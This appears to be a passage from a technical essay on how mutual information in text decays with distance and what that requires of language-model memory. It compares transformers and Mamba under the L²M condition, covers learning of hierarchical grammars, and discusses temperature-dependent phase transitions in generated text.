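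A system with well-separated time scales has a clear plateau. Suppose the state is two switches that flip at random, one with a correlation time of 10 steps and the other with a correlation time of a million. The present state carries two bits. After 100 steps, almost all the information about the fast switch is gone, but the new state still contains 0.999 bits of information about the original state. After 10,000 steps, it still contains 0.95 bits. The slow switch is an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state 1,000 steps later, with an error of 0.006 bits. Wentworth and Lorell give this kind of time-scale separation as one of their main examples. Any two agents interested in that range of times would have good reason to track the slow switch.

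At a critical point, whether there is a plateau depends on how one measures distance. The information a ring of spins carries about the central spin falls by about 16% each time the ring's radius doubles, but by only 0.025% from radius 1,000 to 1,001. A test based on the loss per step would therefore show plateaus everywhere at large distances, while one based on the loss per doubling would show none. The second test is more useful here, because a variable that persists over one extra site gives no reason to prefer one scale to another.

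If we look for plateaus, we therefore keep the agreement between agents where scales are well separated, but give up the claim that every range of distances has its own natural latents. Power laws and plateaus can also occur together. In Kühn and Rosenow's grammar, for example, the staircase averages out to a power law, and each of its steps is a plateau. In written text, the features most likely to produce plateaus are those that last for a whole document, such as its language and subject. Scenes and topics could produce shorter plateaus if they had a few typical lengths, but if their lengths vary continuously, the plateaus would blur into a smooth decline.

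## What slow decay demands of language models, and what they learn from it

A language model that reads from left to right can use earlier text only through what it has stored. The two halves of a text share more information as the text gets longer, so the model must be able to store more. Chen and colleagues made this requirement precise as the long-context language modeling (L²M) condition.

### The L²M condition

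Suppose a model has read the first N tokens of a text and must predict the next N. Chen and colleagues define its history state as the smallest set of numbers stored from past tokens that, together with the current token, determines all the model's later predictions.

When the model generates its own text, the first half can influence the second only through the history state and the last token. These therefore screen off one half from the other, and the halves can't share more bits than the state and that token can hold. If the state consists of d numbers that hold at most C bits each, and the vocabulary has M tokens, then

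I(first half; second half) ≤ Cd + log₂ M.

At 16-bit precision, C is at most 16. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for continuous numbers, which assumes that a tiny change in the state changes the predictions' uncertainty only slightly.

In real text, the shared information seems to grow as N^β, with β probably between 0.6 and 0.8. A model that captures all of it at every length therefore needs a history state that grows at least as fast as N^β. Either the state grows as the model reads, or longer texts require larger models.

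The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model with enough memory may still store the wrong information. It is also strict, because it requires the model to capture all the shared information. In Dębowski's Santa Fe process with a = 1.25, for example, a model with room for only the 1,000 most common facts violates the condition once the text is long enough. But only about 15% of statements concern the other facts, and the model loses at most one bit on each of those, so it loses at most about 0.15 bits per statement on average, however long the text becomes.

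### Memories that grow and memories that don't

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, computes two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the current token with all the stored keys in each layer and averages the corresponding values, giving more weight to closer matches. The keys and values make up the history state, which grows in proportion to N. This is faster than N^β for any β below 1, so a transformer of fixed size satisfies the condition. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 12 layers with keys and values of 768 numbers each, so it stores 18,432 numbers per token.

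A recurrent model instead updates a state of fixed size after each token. State-space models are recurrent models in which the new state is a linear function of the old state and the new input. The best-known example is Mamba. Earlier state-space models updated their state in the same way whatever the token, while Mamba can keep its state almost unchanged after an irrelevant token or overwrite most of it after an important one (Gu and Dao, 2023, *Mamba*). But the state never grows, so a Mamba model of fixed size must violate the condition at some length.

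Chen and colleagues argue in their conference slides that neither architecture is optimal. If a text grows from 4,096 tokens to about a million, a transformer's history state grows by a factor of 256, and the number of comparisons between tokens grows by a factor of about 65,000. With β = 0.8, the condition requires the state to grow only by a factor of 84. They leave open whether some form of sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others, could come close to that minimum.

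### Experiments on artificial sequences and old books

Chen and colleagues tested the condition by training GPT-2, Mamba and Mamba-2 from scratch. They began with the three-copy Gaussian sequences, in which bipartite information grows as a power law. They stacked 64 independent copies, which made each "token" a list of 64 numbers and brought the amount of shared information closer to that of text. The sequences were 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens long. The models never saw the same sequence twice, so they couldn't memorize the data.

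These sequences have a known formula, so we can calculate the best possible prediction at every position and measure how far each model falls short of it. With natural text, we can measure only the total loss, which also includes uncertainty that no model could remove.

At 256 tokens, Mamba performed about as well as GPT-2. GPT-2's error stayed roughly constant as the sequences got longer, while the errors of the smaller Mamba and Mamba-2 models increased. At 4,096 tokens, only much larger Mamba and Mamba-2 models came close to GPT-2's error.

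The second experiment used 4,096-token passages from the old books in PG19 and compared only GPT-2 and Mamba. The smallest models, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million, performed similarly early in a passage, but GPT-2 was better at later positions. GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, had a similar advantage over Mamba-370M. It did worse than Mamba-790M early in a passage but caught up later, although it has less than half as many parameters.

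The table gives the average loss in bits per token, where lower is better, and the size of each model's history state halfway through a passage. The state sizes follow from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Average loss on PG19 | Numbers stored after 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125M) | 4.29 bits | 37.7 million |
| Mamba-130M | 4.49 bits | 0.59 million |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 4.00 bits | 101 million |
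| Mamba-370M | 4.15 bits | 1.57 million |
| Mamba-790M | 3.99 bits | 2.36 million |

Chen and colleagues note that these averages are very close to the losses at later positions, because early positions make up a small part of a 4,096-token passage. The gap at later positions is therefore about 0.19 bits per token for the smallest pair and 0.15 bits for the next.

They also caution that the results don't show Mamba to be an inferior architecture. Mamba's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so a larger Mamba can be more efficient in practice than a smaller transformer. They claim only that the models' ability to capture long-range dependence is consistent with the condition.

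### Whether Mamba ran out of memory

The condition would lead us to expect this pattern, but the counting argument behind the condition can't explain the pattern, because the Mamba models had far more memory than they needed.

According to Gu and Dao, each Mamba layer has twice as many channels as the model's width, and they stored 16 numbers per channel in their main tests. The 130M model has 24 layers and a width of 768, so its state contains 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is over 9 million bits. The first half of a passage, 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, contains at most about 32,000 bits. The state could therefore hold almost 300 copies of it, or twice as many at the 32-bit precision that Chen and colleagues used in training.

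Not all of those bits are usable, but even one usable bit per number could store the first half 18 times. The two halves also share only about 2,000 bits, far less than the first half contains. If the curves fitted by Chen and colleagues held for longer texts, the shared information wouldn't reach 9 million bits until texts were on the order of 100 million tokens long. The artificial sequences share a similar amount of information, so the models had ample capacity for those too.

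The comparison between the larger models supports the same conclusion. Halfway through a passage, Mamba-790M stores about one fortieth as many numbers as GPT-2 Medium, yet their average losses are almost equal. GPT-2 stores more than Mamba-130M after only 32 tokens, but GPT-2's advantage appears much later. The gap must therefore come from how the models learn to use their states.

Mamba may have been at a disadvantage in the experiment on old books because Chen and colleagues trained every model with the same low peak learning rate, 0.00005. For models of about 125 million parameters, Gu and Dao used a rate 60 times higher, although their batches were also about 16 times larger, which usually allows a higher rate. Their Mamba models matched transformers with a more modern design than GPT-2 at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. In their experiments on DNA, the best rate for Mamba was four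 times the best rate for transformers.

In another experiment by Gu and Dao, extra memory helped little unless the model could adjust how it used that memory for each token. They increased the number of stored values per channel from 1 to 16 in a model with about 370 million parameters, which added only about 1% more parameters. The loss fell by 0.01 bits per token when the rules for writing to and reading from the state were the same for every token, and by 0.16 bits when the rules could depend on the token. The larger drop is about the same as the gap between GPT-2 and Mamba on PG19. Even with one value per channel, the state could have held the whole context several times over, so the larger state evidently helped for some reason other than its total capacity in bits.

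A likely reason is interference between stored items. A Mamba layer writes each token into its state along a direction specified by 16 numbers, and reads along another such direction. At most 16 of these directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if a layer keeps more than 16 items for a long time, reading one also picks up traces of the others. The 24 layers of the 130M model have only 384 perpendicular directions in total, while each layer of a transformer has a separate entry for each of the 2,048 tokens. This isn't a strict limit, because later layers may be able to separate overlapping items, but it could make a state difficult to use long before its capacity in bits is full.

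### What a fixed state does well

A model with a fixed-size state can carry information over long distances when it has little to remember. Gu and Dao trained small models to recall which symbol had followed a given symbol earlier in a sequence. For example, a model that has seen "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million. No other model they tested worked beyond twice the training length. The task requires remembering only one association and ignoring everything in between, so a small state is enough at any distance.

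They also trained Mamba to tell which of five species of great ape a stretch of DNA came from. A model with 7 million parameters was right 30% of the time with 1,024 bases and 81% with about a million, compared with 20% for guessing. The species is a single hidden variable that every part of the sequence reveals slightly, like the bias of a coin. A longer sequence provides more evidence about the species, but storing the answer never takes more than 2.3 bits. Both tasks have dependence over very long distances, but neither requires a memory that grows as a power of the length.

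### Newer models and longer contexts

*L-CUBE*, a 2026 benchmark, uses artificial Gaussian sequences to separate a model's ability to capture long-range dependence from its knowledge of language. Transformers captured the long-range patterns at every length tested, while state-space models eventually reached a ceiling. This supports the earlier result on the same kind of data. However, all the architectures improved at similar rates with more computing power, starting from different levels.

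Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that state-space models often perform much worse on natural text as the context grows, and that recent work attributes this to exponential decay in their memory. Mamba's parameters before training show how this could happen. They make stored values fade by a factor of e over periods ranging from less than one token to about 1,000 tokens, so even the slowest-fading values keep only about 13% of their strength after 2,048 tokens.

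A sum of exponentials with such a wide range of time scales can approximate a power law up to about 1,000 tokens. To keep information for longer, the model has to learn to slow or stop the decay when it reads irrelevant tokens. The recall task shows that Mamba can learn this for a single association, but ordinary text contains many facts that may matter later.

A model can also fail on longer texts because it wasn't trained on texts that long. In *From Collapse to Control*, Shen (2026) extended the contexts of several Mamba models, including some hybrids with attention layers, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 64,000, without further training or any loss of accuracy on short texts. In the pure Mamba models, the change didn't enlarge the state, so a lack of memory can't have caused the original limit.

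Hybrids easily satisfy the L²M condition. A single attention layer of width 768 stores 1,536 numbers per token, so its memory exceeds the entire state of Mamba-130M after 384 tokens. But when Gu and Dao alternated Mamba and attention layers, the hybrid did only slightly better than Mamba alone on contexts of about 2,000 tokens. This is further evidence that memory size wasn't the main constraint at that length.

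A memory that grows with the text doesn't guarantee that a model will use distant text well. In *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, Bansal (2026) briefly trained a transformer, Qwen3-4B, on the text it was about to be questioned about. Average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. The original model already had a key and a value for every token it read, so the improvement came from using the text better.

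The model may also not need distant text most of the time. *Learning When to Attend* describes a model that learns when nearby text is enough and when to look further back. This saves computation, but the L²M condition still applies, because the model must keep distant information available for when it needs it.

### How the usable range grows with training data

Before a model can use a distant token, it has to learn from a limited amount of training data that the token matters. Slow decay makes this easier, and a simple estimate shows by how much. Suppose someone estimates the correlation between two positions from P independent texts. The random error is about 1/√P, so the smallest mutual information one can detect, which depends on the square of the correlation, is proportional to 1/P. If the information falls as r^(−α), the greatest distance at which one can detect it grows as

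r* ∝ P^(1/α).

Ten times as much data extends the range tenfold when α = 1, a hundredfold when α = 0.5, and about threefold when α = 2. In the constant relay, where information falls exponentially, the same increase adds only about 11 steps, whatever the range was before.

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired by deep neural networks*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) study how the usable context grows with training data. Kühn and Rosenow describe this work as connecting the long-range correlations of tree-shaped grammars to the internal representations networks learn and to how the networks' performance improves with more data. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) extend the theory to data whose features have power-law frequencies.

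Cagnetta and Wyart use a type of grammar in which each hidden symbol can produce any of m equally likely groups of children and no others. Kühn and Rosenow tested an example with 16 symbols, where each parent can produce four different groups of three children. The 16 parents can therefore produce only 64 of the 4,096 possible groups of three. With five levels of branching, each text has 243 tokens.

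A learner could discover the hidden symbols of such a grammar without labels. If two triples of tokens can come from the same parent, then given that parent, the rest of the text is independent of which triple appears. Both triples therefore have the same statistical relation to the text around them, and a learner could use the long-range correlations to sort the 64 triples into 16 sets. The smallest sufficient summary is built in the same way, by grouping pasts that lead to the same predictions.

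### Learning a hierarchy one level at a time

Once a learner has recovered the lowest hidden symbols, it can treat them as a shorter text and repeat the process. Distant dependence also becomes easier to detect, because fewer branches separate symbols higher in the tree.

In the binary tree with 5% flips, two leaves whose common ancestor is ten levels up are 20 edges apart and share about 0.01 bits. The hidden symbols five levels above those leaves are 10 edges apart and share about 0.09 bits. A pair of these hidden symbols is therefore about eight times as informative as a pair of leaves, although each text contains fewer such pairs. A learner would get the full benefit only if it could recover the hidden symbols exactly, as it can in Kühn and Rosenow's main grammar.

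An algorithm called belief propagation gives the best predictions for such a grammar. For each symbol a hidden node might have, the algorithm uses information from the node's children to calculate the probability of the tokens below it. With 16 symbols, the result is a list of 16 numbers, however many tokens are below the node. The node passes this list up to its parent, and other lists pass back down to the token being predicted. The time for each prediction grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, which is 2,047 for a text of 1,024 tokens.

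Transformers can learn to approximate this algorithm from examples. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on texts from a binary tree that uses the same rules at every level. Kühn and Rosenow report that the trained transformers could reconstruct correlations over successively longer distances and approximate exact inference.

This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the lists that belief propagation passes upward are compact summaries of regions of text. But the experiment used a grammar in which such summaries exist by design. The Wall Street Journal parse trees show that English sentences don't have this property if we use ordinary grammatical labels as the hidden symbols. A network trained on English may have no equally short list to find, or may need one that linguists haven't described.

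### Whether generated text has the same decay

A model that has learned long-range dependence should also reproduce it when generating text, but whether it does depends on the sampling temperature. Kühn and Rosenow summarize several experiments on this, including one in which Lippi and colleagues (2019) generated text with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network with a fixed-size state. The temperature strongly affected word frequencies and long-range correlations, and the text most closely resembled natural language at an intermediate temperature.

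Later studies looked for a phase transition in text generated by language models. In 2023, Sebastián Bahamondes measured correlations between tokens in text from GPT-2 and reported that the text became nearly deterministic below a critical temperature of about 0.1. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*, generated texts with two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They replaced each word with its part of speech and analysed sequences of 512 tags. The texts were repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones. Near the boundary between the two, correlations fell as a power law and the statistics settled slowly, as they do in a magnet near its critical temperature.

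The repetitive texts do resemble a magnet's ordered phase in one respect. If different texts repeat different sentences, mutual information levels off with distance, as it does in a collection of documents in several languages.

But the power law isn't unique to the critical temperature. According to Kühn and Rosenow, Nakaishi and his co-authors found power-law correlations through much of the high-temperature phase, and faster decay only at still higher temperatures. Kühn and Rosenow's own grammar had power laws at every temperature, but that result is for exact predictions on a fixed tree and doesn't rule out a transition in a trained model. They also cite a study of context-sensitive grammars, in which the rules for a symbol can depend on its neighbours. It reports a real transition when a temperature-like parameter of the grammar changes.

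There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a model with a fixed context window has an exact critical point. Gu and Dao give Pythia's training context as 2,048 tokens. If the model generates a long text by choosing each token from only the previous 2,048, those tokens are the state of a Markov chain with an enormous but finite number of states. At any temperature above zero, ordinary sampling can pick any token next, so the chain can reach every state and has no fixed period. By Lin and Tegmark's result, its correlations must eventually fall exponentially.

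The probabilities also change smoothly with temperature, so such a chain can't have the sharp transition that an infinite magnet has. The same is true of a recurrent model with a fixed state of limited precision, as long as it can always return to any state it has left.

This argument has little practical importance for texts of 512 tokens, which fit inside the window. At low temperature, the exponential decay may also begin only after an extremely large number of repetitions. A finite magnet has no exact transition either, but physicists learn about the infinite magnet by studying how the behaviour of finite ones changes with size. The equivalent test for language models would be to repeat the measurement with longer and longer windows and texts, and check whether the change between repetitive and incoherent output becomes sharper.

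### What a growing memory says about internal summaries

The L²M condition requires a model's memory to grow as a power of the text's length. A transformer's memory grows in proportion to length whatever the text contains. It would grow just as fast on one symbol repeated a million times, which needs a summary of at most 16 bits. Gu and Dao observe that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all." We therefore can't infer from the size of a transformer's history state how large a summary would be enough to predict the text, so the state's growth isn't evidence against the idea that models store compact summaries.

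A transformer with GPT-2's dimensions would store about 19 million numbers while reading a 1,024-token text from Kühn and Rosenow's grammar. An exact summary of any prefix needs at most 40 bits. If the transformer's predictions were perfect, that summary would have to be computable from those numbers. But it would also be computable from a plain copy of the text, so this doesn't show that the model has computed the summary or uses it.

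A fixed-size state eventually forces a model to summarize, but Mamba-130M's state has enough bits to store about 600,000 tokens word for word. Its capacity therefore doesn't require compact summaries at the lengths in these experiments. Any summaries in the state would have to come from training or from the difficulty of keeping items separate.

A growing memory is also compatible with compact summaries at every level. A model could keep only a few numbers for each sentence, scene and chapter, and its total memory could still grow like N^0.8 as a book adds more of them. To find out whether a real model works this way, researchers would have to look inside it. They could change a variable that seems to represent the current scene and check whether predictions about later passages change accordingly, while predictions that depend only on the last few words stay the same.

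Even a positive result wouldn't show that the variable matches a human concept. In an artificial grammar, researchers can compare what a network has learned with the hidden symbols that generated the text. Real text has no known hidden symbols to compare against, and a variable can be useful for prediction without corresponding to any word or category people use. Finding the same variable in models with different architectures and training data would be evidence for the convergence claim, but showing that people use it too would require evidence about people.
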